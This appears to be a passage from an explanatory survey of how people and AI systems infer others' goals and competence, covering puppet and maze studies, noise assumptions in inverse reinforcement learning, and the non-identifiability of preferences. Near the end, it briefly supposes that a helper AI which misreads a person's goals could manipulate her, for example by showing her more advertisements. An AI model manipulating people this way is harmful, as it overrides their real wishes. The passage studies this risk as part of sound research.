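These experiments show that children can use what they know about an agent's desires, costs or knowledge to infer something they don't know. But the children already knew what the puppets liked when they judged climbing ability, and could see the distances when they judged preference, so neither task required them to estimate both reward and ability from the same behaviour.

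A task for adults comes closer. An agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and may collect an orange package, a white package or neither on the way. Observers don't know how hard each terrain is to cross or how valuable each package is to the agent, so they have to estimate both from the path. A detour around one terrain suggests that the terrain is hard to cross, and a detour to a package suggests that the package is valuable. In the example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, the model infers that blue terrain is easier to cross than pink and that the white package is worth more than the orange one. A 2015 conference paper on joint inferences of this kind, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that the model fits people's judgments better than simple goal inference does.

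Even this model needs assumptions to separate costs from rewards, because someone who climbs a tree and picks an apple may like apples or like climbing. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails.

### Competence and blame

Judgments of ability affect moral judgments too. If someone refuses to help, we usually blame them more when helping would have been easy. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Julian Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz tested whether toddlers do the same.

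Two-year-olds watched two puppets try to make a toy play music. One succeeded on the first try, while the other needed several. Toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet and said it was nicer. In another version, a parent then asked for help with the toy and both puppets refused. Toddlers still preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but now said the less competent one was nicer.

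The simplest explanation for the second result is that toddlers used each puppet's ability to interpret its refusal. A puppet that could easily have helped probably didn't want to, while the other may have found helping too hard. The first result looks like a halo effect, in which one good quality makes someone seem good in other ways, since skill with a toy isn't evidence of kindness. But a halo effect can't explain the second result, because the competent puppet was just as competent after refusing. Toddlers weren't simply rewarding visible effort either, since the puppet that tried longer seemed less nice until both had refused.

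Toddlers also take account of how hard a task is for the person who needs help, as Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that adults may mistake a lack of competence for a lack of goodwill. When someone fails to do us an easy favour, we tend to conclude that they don't care, although they may have meant to help and planned badly. We may also wrongly assume that the favour is as easy for them as it would be for us.

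### Good plans and lucky results

The puppet experiments are mostly about how much effort an action takes or what the agent knows, but people also judge how well others think. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate the intelligence of a cartoon mouse as it searched a maze for a treat. The mouse knew the layout but not where the treat was, so a foolish search could find the treat sooner than a sensible one.

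A planner generated the animations, and it could depart from an uninformed, optimal search in three ways. It could choose noisily, forget which squares it had checked, or know in advance where the treat was. Prior knowledge represented luck, because it led the mouse to the treat sooner than its view of the maze would justify.

In the first experiment, 12 people rated 30 animations from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent). They gave mice that searched optimally 4.7 when the treat turned up quickly and 4.6 when it didn't. Slightly noisy mice received 4.1, mice with prior knowledge 3.9, and noisy mice that also forgot where they had been 3.0. A highly forgetful, random mouse received 1.6. So people judged how the mouse searched more than how quickly it found the treat, and they penalised forgetting more than occasional wrong turns.

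The second experiment tested 30 people online, and about half of its 40 animations stopped before the mouse found the treat. This time, people rated lucky optimal mice higher than unlucky ones, by 4.5 to 4.1. A statistical procedure divided the participants into two groups that gave very different ratings:

| Mouse | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal search, lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
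| Optimal search, unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Prior knowledge of the treat | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Slightly noisy search | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Good choice of room, result unseen | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice of room, result unseen | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Highly forgetful and inefficient | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The strategy group contained 19 of the 30 participants, or 63%. The size of the outcome group is less clear, because subtraction gives 11 but the paper reports 8 when it compares the groups with participants' accounts of how they decided. Two independent raters agreed on 27 of those accounts, classifying 19 as strategy and 8 as outcome.

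People's own accounts are more independent evidence for two types of people than their ratings are. The procedure grouped people by how their ratings correlated with the quality of the search, the number of moves and the number of squares revisited, so the groups' ratings were bound to differ somewhat. Even in the strategy group, though, a good choice of room earned only about 0.3 points more than a poor one when the result was hidden.

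Kryven and colleagues suggest that some people credited successful mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell, so the outcome group may not have been valuing luck for its own sake. If so, they were partly right, because the researchers had animated some of the mice to know where the treat was. The outcome group may have been judging whether the mouse had true beliefs, while the strategy group judged how well it searched without that knowledge.

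Kryven, Ullman and colleagues' later paper, *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), reports three experiments with this kind of maze search. Participants considered both planning and outcome, but differed in how much weight they gave each. They still judged the quality of a plan when they hadn't seen its outcome. The weights correlated with people's capacity for cognitive reflection, which tests typically measure with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The paper proposes that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and fall back on outcomes when they don't.

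Judging a plan requires some idea of what a better plan would have been. In her 2018 thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven measured how well observers could plan. Most could plan optimally one to five decisions ahead. Better planners gave more credit for efficiency, while weaker planners were more likely to give credit for outcomes. Across the five experiments, most people judged agents by their efficiency and a minority judged them by outcomes.

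Baker and colleagues had left open whether observers understand others by simulating them with their own planning abilities. Simulation would explain Kryven's result, but a general theory of rational action could too, because an observer who uses one also has to work out the best route, and a poor planner may be unable to. Inattention is another possible explanation, since participants who paid little attention might have both planned badly and judged by results.

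### Effort, speed and shared tasks

Ability is easy to confuse with effort. Someone who fails to lift one end of a table may be weak, or may not be trying. A lighter table would help distinguish the two, because a weak person who is trying should be able to lift it.

People may also use simpler evidence, such as the rewards someone receives. *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards* (Rollwage, Pannach et al., 2020) found that rewards affect how hard people think someone has worked. This is reasonable if hard work usually earns more. But if the size of a reward depends on luck, an observer who relies on it will credit lucky people with effort they didn't make.

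Speed is another simple cue, and people don't always treat it as a sign of ability. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports a series of studies in which people read descriptions of slow and fast thinkers and rated the slow ones as more intelligent. One of the researchers, De Neys, told PsyPost that the preference held in different countries and even when both thinkers scored 95%. AI models showed almost the same pattern.

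In the drift-diffusion model, if two people work on the same problems with equal accuracy, the slower one is more cautious but less efficient. An observer who measured competence by efficiency would therefore prefer the faster one. People who prefer the slower one may value caution, or they may assume that thinking longer means thinking better.

Working with someone also requires some estimate of how much effort each action will take them. In *Computing Joint Action Costs*, 60 pairs of people did a joint object-matching task, in which a participant chose between plans that required different amounts of movement from each partner. They tended to choose plans that required less combined movement. Trials took an average of 4.55 seconds when they did so and 4.78 seconds when they didn't, and the less efficient choices were slower for 55 of the 60 pairs. The researchers didn't test this difference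 statistically because people made so few inefficient choices.

People might make such choices without calculating a total. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* supports this idea, and also describes earlier observations that people held doors open more often when those behind them were close, and when there were two followers instead of one. A wish to reduce the group's total effort would explain this, but so would a rule to hold the door for anyone nearby, especially for more than one person.

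These tasks show that people consider how much effort an action takes their partner, but people can judge that by looking at distances. To show that people estimate a partner's competence, a task would have to make the same action harder for one partner than for another, and let people learn this from how the partners behave.

### From average ratings to individual reasoning

A model can match people's average ratings even if it describes no individual's reasoning. In the second mouse experiment, the strategy group gave luck no credit, while the outcome group rated lucky mice 1.6 points higher than unlucky ones. The averages, 4.5 for lucky optimal mice and 4.1 for unlucky ones, could also have come from everyone giving luck a little credit.

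The same could happen with the toy on the shelf. After seeing the child leave it there, a Bayesian observer gives about a third of the probability to each of the three remaining explanations: she wants the toy but climbs badly, she climbs well but doesn't want it, or she climbs badly and doesn't want it. Suppose instead that each person is certain of one explanation, and that a third of people choose each. The average rating is then 33% for wanting the toy and 67% for being a poor climber, almost exactly as the model predicts, even though no one has weighed the possibilities.

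Results from children raise a similar problem, because each child usually answers only one or two questions, each with two possible answers. If 80% of children answer correctly, all of those children may have reasoned out the answer. It is also possible that only 60% did, and that the other 40% guessed and half of them were right.

Children can also get many of the answers by following simple rules. In the climbing experiment, a child could pick the right puppet without comparing amounts, by assuming that a puppet that passes up its favourite treat can't get it. Researchers could test whether children use this rule or the full calculation by varying how strongly the puppet prefers crackers. If it values them at 5 instead of 10, leaving them shows only that the effort of climbing is greater than 2. Children who weigh effort against reward should then be less sure that the puppet can't climb,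 while children who use the rule should be just as sure as before.

People could have rated the mice by counting moves and revisited squares instead of evaluating the search. In the first experiment, Kryven and colleagues' ranking of the searches explained 53.7% of the variation in ratings, while moves and revisits together explained 31.5%. In the second, moves and revisits explained slightly more than the ranking (36.4%, compared with 34.6%). The ranking explained more in the strategy group (44.3%, compared with 35%), and moves and revisits explained more in the outcome group (55%, compared with 21.8%), but the researchers had used these same measures to form the groups.

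The cues can't explain everything, because the strategy group still preferred the better choice when an animation stopped after the mouse had chosen a room, with no final result to judge. This suggests that these people assess how well an agent plans when they know what it wants. It doesn't show that they can infer its goal at the same time, because everyone knew the mouse was looking for a treat.

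Stronger evidence would come from asking the same person about both the agent's goal and its competence, and checking whether the answers depend on each other. In the shelf example, an observer should put the probability that the child wants the toy at 50% after learning that she climbs badly, and at about 0.03% after learning that she climbs well. If a person judged desire only from whether the child took the toy, learning how well she climbs would not change the answer.

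## What does a wrong assumption about competence cost?

A wrong β does no harm when there is one demonstrator, plenty of data and a reward function that can take any size. Because of the scale ambiguity, the error only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes twice Ben's true β infers that a window seat is worth half as much to him as it really is, but would still book him one.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they learn a reward function in one environment and plan with it in another. They measure rewards in units of the demonstrator's temperature (1/β), which lets them set that temperature to 1 "without loss of generality". Any noise they allow in the second environment must then be in the same units.

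### When the reward can't take any size

A wrong β causes errors once something else fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a woman can buy coffee from a kiosk at her door or walk three minutes further to a café. The observer knows that each minute of walking has a penalty of 1. She goes to the café 88% of the time. Her β is really 2, so the café's coffee is worth 4 more to her than the kiosk's. The table shows what observers with different values of β infer, and how often they expect her to go if the café moves five minutes away.

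| Assumed β | Extra value of the café's coffee | Predicted visits after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.2 | practically 0% |

The observer who assumes too much noise in her choices makes the worse mistake here. He thinks only a strong preference could have got such a careless person to the café so often, so he expects her to keep going there.

A prior can also fix the size of the rewards. If the observer expects most differences in value to be around 1, he can't simply double them all to make up for halving β.

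A wrong β can also reverse the conclusion when an observer pools evidence from several people. Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer the same one of two options, A or B, and it is worth 1 more to them than the other. Ann's β is 2 and Ben's is 0.5. Ann chooses A once, and Ben chooses B three times. Ann's choice makes A exp(2) times as probable as B, and Ben's choices together make B exp(1.5) times as probable as A, so the probability that they prefer A is 62%. An observer who assumes a β of 1 for both gives every choice equal weight and puts that probability at 12%. From Ann's choice alone, the observer would have concluded that they prefer A whatever positive β it assumed.

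Finally, β determines how fast an observer becomes confident, as in the example of the ten steps along the street. This matters most when there is little data.

### Is it safer to assume too much noise?

Recent methods still often take β as given. Villin and colleagues prove guarantees in which the extra error from a wrong β is proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues gave their method the true β in the main experiments, then separately tested the effect of a wrong value.

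Their method learns an approximate probability distribution over the values of actions and infers the rewards from it. They chose four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour on a grid, from random to optimal. They trained the method on every pairing of an assumed β with a demonstrator's true β, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action.

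With little data, the method did better when it assumed the demonstrator was noisier than it really was. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on β itself. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating β is better than overestimating it.

It is odd that a false β beat the true one. If an observer's prior and model are right and it calculates exactly, no false β can raise the average log probability it gives to the true reward. The advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the method's approximations, a prior that didn't suit the test, or the way the test scored the learner. The result is useful to people using this method, but it doesn't hold in general.

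*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, offers broader evidence. A simulated person gave a robot one of three kinds of feedback:

- a demonstration of a path across a grid of coloured tiles
- a comparison, which meant choosing the better of two paths
- an emergency stop, which meant halting the robot partway along a path

The robot had to infer how much the person wanted each of the four colours. It gave each colour a weight and considered only weight vectors of length 1, which fixed the scale of the reward. The researchers compared a robot that assumed a β of 1, one that knew the true β, and one that estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback about known rewards. Each robot then saw five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward.

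When the person was very noisy, the robot that estimated β did much better than the one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as the one that was given the true value. When the person was more careful than a β of 1 implies, assuming 1 did little harm to the robot's later behaviour, but it did increase the error in the weights.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference by how the robot interprets a person's mistake. If the person's choice was worth 2 less to them than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β). That limit is 37% if the robot assumes a β of 0.5, but 0.005% if it assumes 5. A robot that overestimates β will reject the true reward after a single bad choice, while one that underestimates it will still consider several rewards plausible.

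The paper also states that if the demonstrator is perfect, no reward makes the observed choices more probable than the true one does, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof doesn't establish this. Suppose red tiles are worth 0.8 and blue ones 0.6, and a perfect demonstrator prefers a path with one red tile to a path with one blue tile. Weights of 1 for red and 0 for blue have the same length as the true weights, but make that choice more probable. The case for erring on the low side therefore rests on the simulations and the argument about mistakes.

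Underestimating β can also lead a robot to ask worse questions. Ghosal and colleagues found that a robot learns more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people are careful, but less when people are noisy. A noisy demonstration can follow any of many uninformative paths, while the robot can choose the two paths in a comparison so that either answer is useful. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. It learned less mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback, not because it misread the answers.

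Seven people then gave feedback on the same kind of grid. Demonstrations were difficult because the figure moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and people answered them almost perfectly. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture of feedback types it chose itself (p = 0.0001), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). All 35 trials came from these seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated the trials as independent. The researchers could estimate β because they told people which colours to want, and they acknowledge that this may be hard to do elsewhere.

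### What a known bias can reveal

So far, the only mistake has been a wrong amount of noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ask what happens with systematic biases. They begin with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′|s,a) × (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)).

The maximum is over actions, and the reward can also depend on the next state. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives a range of biased planners:

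| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Noisy choice |
| The probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism or a false sense of control |
| The rewards | Losses count for more than gains |
| The sum of present and future rewards | Only the most intense moment counts |
| The discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

One study found that a biased agent can reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias. This is because a rational agent may do the same thing under many reward functions.

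Suppose one path leads to a distant prize worth 4, and another leads to a nearby prize worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A far-sighted walker who can take only one path goes to the distant prize either way, so the observer learns nothing about the nearby one. A short-sighted walker can't see the distant prize. She takes the near path if its prize is worth 1, and picks a path at random if it is worth 0. If the observer knows she is short-sighted and sees her take the near path, the probability that the nearby prize is worth 1 rises from 50% to 67%. If she takes the other path, that probability falls to zero. The observer learns nothing about the distant prize from her choices, because she doesn't know it is there.

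Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew both the type of bias and its strength. After 30 steps, every type of bias except the one about losses and gains led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at some strength. This comparison favours the biases because it uses each one at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. It therefore doesn't show that the biases people actually have help inference, only that a bias can.

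In a driving simulator, a car had to merge into the next lane, and its driver gave one of four possible weights to speed. The observer gave the true weight an average probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% with five steps and 25% with seven, which is no better than guessing among the four. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's log losses.) The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever weight they gave speed, while the others drove off the road to overtake if they gave it enough weight.

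### When the observer has the wrong bias in mind

The same short-sighted walker can badly mislead an observer who thinks she is far-sighted. Suppose the nearby prize could also be worth 6, and all three values are equally likely beforehand. It is really worth 1, and she takes the near path. The table shows what two observers conclude:

| Value of the nearby prize | Observer knows she is short-sighted | Observer assumes she is far-sighted, with a β of 2 |
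|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 40% | 99.7% |

Before the walk, both observers gave the true value a probability of 33%. The mistaken one would have done better not to watch.

Chan and colleagues found the same in their simulations. An observer who assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a β of 10 sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. This assumption reduced accuracy by much more than accuracy varied between biases that the observer modelled correctly. But in many cases the observer could infer the agent's goals well by knowing the type of bias, without knowing its exact strength. Even confusing one kind of short-sightedness with another, such as heavy discounting with a limited horizon, led to much better inferences than assuming the agent was just noisy.

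Ghosal and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found that a Boltzmann model with an estimated β often works well for biased people. In one test, simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and gave too much weight to intense moments. On a scale where 0 is as good as being given the reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random, the robot's loss was 0.37 when β was fixed at 1, 0.11 when β was estimated, and 0.05 when the robot was given the exact biases. The margins of error, about 0.1 each, are too wide to separate the last two.

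The two results are consistent because Chan and colleagues held β at 10, which makes an observer very confident. An observer who wrongly thinks the walker is far-sighted but assumes a β of 0.1 gives the true value of the nearby prize a probability of 31%, close to its starting probability. As with a missing goal, a low β limits the damage, but the error grows if the observer repeats the mistake. After 20 walks along the near path, even this observer thinks a value of 6 is about 170 times as probable as a value of 1.

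Estimating β does not help with every bias either. Ghosal and colleagues found that it made no difference for simulated people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. For extremely short-sighted people, a Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour almost exactly, but a robot using it still learned the reward less well than a robot that knew the bias. Nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well, so a close fit was not evidence that the robot had found the right one.

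### Which errors leave the reward usable?

Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how a demonstrator can differ from the observer's model without making the inferred reward misleading. They assume the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, so lack of data can't cause the errors.

Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, a wrong assumption about competence does no harm if the observer only wants to know the best action in each state and the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. The observer infers values from the logarithms of the actions' probabilities, so the most frequent action always gets the highest value. This holds even if the demonstrator is far noisier than the observer thinks, or noisy in a different way. Alice doesn't meet the condition, because she buys doughnuts more often than the lunch she prefers.

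The requirements are much stricter if the observer wants to rank every possible policy correctly. The observer can then be wrong about β, but the rest of the model must be right. Suppose soup is worth 10 to someone, salad 9 and a sandwich 0. She chooses soup 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, because when she slips she picks at random. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that soup is best, but wrongly infers that salad and the sandwich are equally good. This mistake matters when soup is unavailable and the observer has to choose between the other two for her.

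Assuming the wrong discount factor can also do harm. If someone with a γ of 0.5 is indifferent between 5 now and a prize one step later, the prize is worth 10 to her. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.99 would value it at about 5.05, and would wrongly give her 6 instead of the prize if both were available immediately.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with the more optimistic result, which depends on which action is most frequent and not on how far the behaviour departs from the model. A large departure is therefore harmless if the best action remains the most frequent, but even a tiny one does harm if another action becomes the most frequent.

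Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in behaviour, if designed to mislead the observer, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so improving the model is worthwhile. They check these conclusions in control tasks with simulated and human data.

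A single choice between two options shows how both can be true. With a β of 1, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more, and raising the figure to 74% adds only 0.05 to that gap. A figure of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% a gap of 6.9. The closer the frequency is to 100%, the more a small change in it changes the inferred gap. But if we know that the gap is never more than 3, an error of one percentage point in the model changes the inferred gap by at most about 0.22, and an error of two points by at most about twice that.

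The multiplier in such a bound also depends on β. Suppose someone values tea 4 units more than coffee but chooses almost at random, with a β of 0.01. She picks tea 51% of the time. If the coffee is slightly nearer and she therefore picks tea only 49% of the time, an observer who knows her β but not the coffee's position infers that she values coffee 4 units more. The two-point drop has shifted the inferred difference in value by 8 units. With a β of 1, the same drop from 51% to 49% would have shifted it by 0.08.

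## Can simplicity or learning replace assumptions about rationality?

In 2015, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even unlimited data would not free an observer from making assumptions about competence, which can do great harm when they are wrong. His essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a hypothetical observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. This is the "easy" problem because it leaves out the work of gathering data and doing calculations, but Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on it in general.

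The table already predicts the person perfectly, so the observer can't learn which part of the behaviour to trust by predicting better. A helper who copies the table will repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, the helper has to know which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error can work for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it can work for designing a city or running a company.

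### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the problem by describing a person as a planner–reward pair, (p, R). The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and the pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π for every situation, so further observation would add nothing. For simplicity, π assigns a single action to each state, and every reward lies between −1 and 1.

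Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π proves this. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out very few planners, because a planner fits the behaviour if it produces π for at least one reward function.

New environments can remove some of the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, but they can't help here. The policy can already cover every environment, and a planner that always returns that policy fits the behaviour in all of them.

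The same gap appears if the observer uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a policy, given a reward function, is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior on planners, P(p), this has no value. The models that jointly estimate a goal and a β have such a prior because they allow only Boltzmann planners and say how probable each β is.

### Three explanations of one lunch

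We can model Alice, who prefers the café but gives in to doughnuts, as an agent with two states. At home, she can set out for the café or stay in. Beside the doughnut shop, she can go in or walk on. She sets out for the café, then goes into the doughnut shop. The sensible explanation is that she wants lunch at the café but can't resist temptation at close range.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three other compatible pairs for any policy. They call these pairs degenerate. For Alice, the pairs have these planners and rewards:

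| Planner | Set out | Stay in | Go in | Walk on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Alice does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With all three planners, Alice sets out and goes into the shop. If the first pair is right, she wants nothing, so no one can help her. If the second is right, she never makes a mistake, and a helper should make it easier for her to enter the shop. If the third is right, everything she does is a mistake, and a helper should keep her at home. None of the three pairs would lead a helper to suggest a route to the café that avoids the shop.

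An observer who can't choose between such explanations risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. They borrow a 2017 result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

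To see why, take the reward function R under which the gap between the best and worst policies is largest, and call that gap D. If the helper's policy falls short of the best by x, it beats the worst by D − x. If the person's real reward function is −R, the worst policy becomes the best, and the helper falls short of it by D − x. Since x and D − x add up to D, at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

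If a helper has to choose Alice's lunch and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method does better in the worst case for a helper with no idea how Alice plans. This doesn't mean that helpers usually do this badly. The paper's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but the bound guarantees a regret of only half the maximum.

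If a helper can influence people, mistaking their goals can give it a reason to manipulate them, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with advertising. Suppose someone buys a product only after seeing an advertisement. She may be rational and want the product whenever she has seen the advertisement, or she may never want it and the advertisement stops her from acting on what she wants. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but a helper who believes the first has a reason to show her more advertisements.

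### Does the simplest explanation win?

No-free-lunch theorems show that no method of learning does well on every possible problem. Researchers usually get around this by preferring simple explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work for inferring an agent's goals and competence from its behaviour.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person takes a million bits. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, and the instruction to do this might take 50 bits. Turning the policy into the greedy pair might take another 50, enough to specify a reward function that returns 1 whenever an action matches the policy and a loop that picks the action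 with the highest reward. The greedy pair is therefore at most 100 bits longer than the simplest pair. Similar arguments apply to the other two degenerate pairs.

A sensible pair also has an opposite that is about as simple. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function R as p would treat −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. This extends the sign ambiguity of β to any planner. Adding or removing the signs takes a few bits, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other.

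These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair for Alice is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its opposite, never adds more than a small number of bits, c. The proofs are short given this definition. The more substantial claim is that ordinary languages are reasonable. They argue for this but don't prove it, because computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The argument is convincing for operations as simple as looping over actions and changing signs.

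However, a pair that is close to the simplest can still be very improbable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that is 100 bits longer than another is practically ruled out. Suppose an artificial version of Alice lives in a city with 10,000 junctions and chooses between two turnings at each. A list of her choices takes 10,000 bits. A program that contains her two lunch values and her discount rate, and calculates every choice from them, might take 500. The shortest greedy pair would probably contain that program and add a few lines, in which case the prior would favour the sensible pair.

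To rule this out for people, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. Their informal statement of the main theorem includes this claim, but they later offer it only as a conjecture. They can't state it exactly, because "sensible" means in line with human judgments about rationality, and formally defining those judgments would probably solve the whole problem.

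They give three reasons to believe the conjecture:

- A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to say how large this error is in every case. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the first two, the person never loses anything, and under the anti-greedy pair she loses exactly 1 at every step.
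- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Within one culture, people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.
- Philosophers, economists and psychologists have looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes, and nobody has found one.

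The first reason is incomplete because it doesn't show that the sensible pair needs information that the policy lacks. A real person's policy is complex too, and it already includes paying more for chocolate after thinking of a high number. The disagreements are better evidence that the pair needs extra information. If two people know exactly how someone behaves and still disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, that suggests her behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer, though one of them may simply be wrong. The failed search is also only weak evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find. The conjecture is plausible for people, whose brains may have no part that works like a reward function, but it remains open.

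The result about opposite signs doesn't rely on the conjecture. Whatever the sensible pair is, its opposite is about as simple, and which of the two is a few bits shorter may depend on the language.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. It seems to penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pair can be nearly as fast as the policy if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut.

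Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, Alice's planner could be indifferent at home and greedy at the shop, with a reward of 1 for going in and 0 for everything else.

### Why the razor still works for subgoals

Baker and colleagues could use the Bayesian Occam's razor to judge when an alien's detours justified inferring a subgoal because they had already assumed a fixed planner. Given that planner, an alien that kept passing through the same square either had a subgoal there or was repeatedly making the same random error.

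If the planner is also unknown, a third possible explanation is that the alien always walks through that square out of habit, whatever it wants. Identifying one of the grid's 136 squares takes about 7 bits, whether the square appears in the reward function as a subgoal or in the planner as a habit. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, and they can predict every path equally well. We can use Occam's razor to choose between goals for a given planner, but not to decide how to divide the explanation between goal and planner.

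It can still help predict what an agent will do. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes the result as neither irrelevant nor a reason to doubt that we can know anything.

 Predicting a person and dividing her behaviour into wants and mistakes are separate tasks, and only the second needs more than data and simplicity.

### Charity

Most of the methods described so far get round the theorem by limiting the planners they consider, and recent work still does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person pursues one reward function throughout but looks further ahead in some states than in others. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are still learning, and assume either that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero or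 that its behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Limiting planners to those that serve their reward functions well isn't enough to identify an agent's goals, because the greedy planner does so perfectly. An observer who looked for the planner and reward function that made Alice as rational as possible could settle on the greedy planner and a function that rewards her for whatever she does.

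In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson discusses a similar problem, how to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The sentences the speaker accepts depend on both what the words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which has the interpreter assume that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and use that assumption to work out what the words mean.

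David Lewis extended this to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The greedy pair can satisfy this principle. Lewis's principle of charity adds that Karl should believe and want roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led.

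Charity rules out the possibilities that Alice wants nothing and that she is always trying to do the opposite of what she does. It doesn't settle whether she likes doughnuts best or merely finds them tempting, because both are ordinary. It can also lead an observer to credit someone who has unusual desires with ordinary ones, and so to treat her successes as mistakes.

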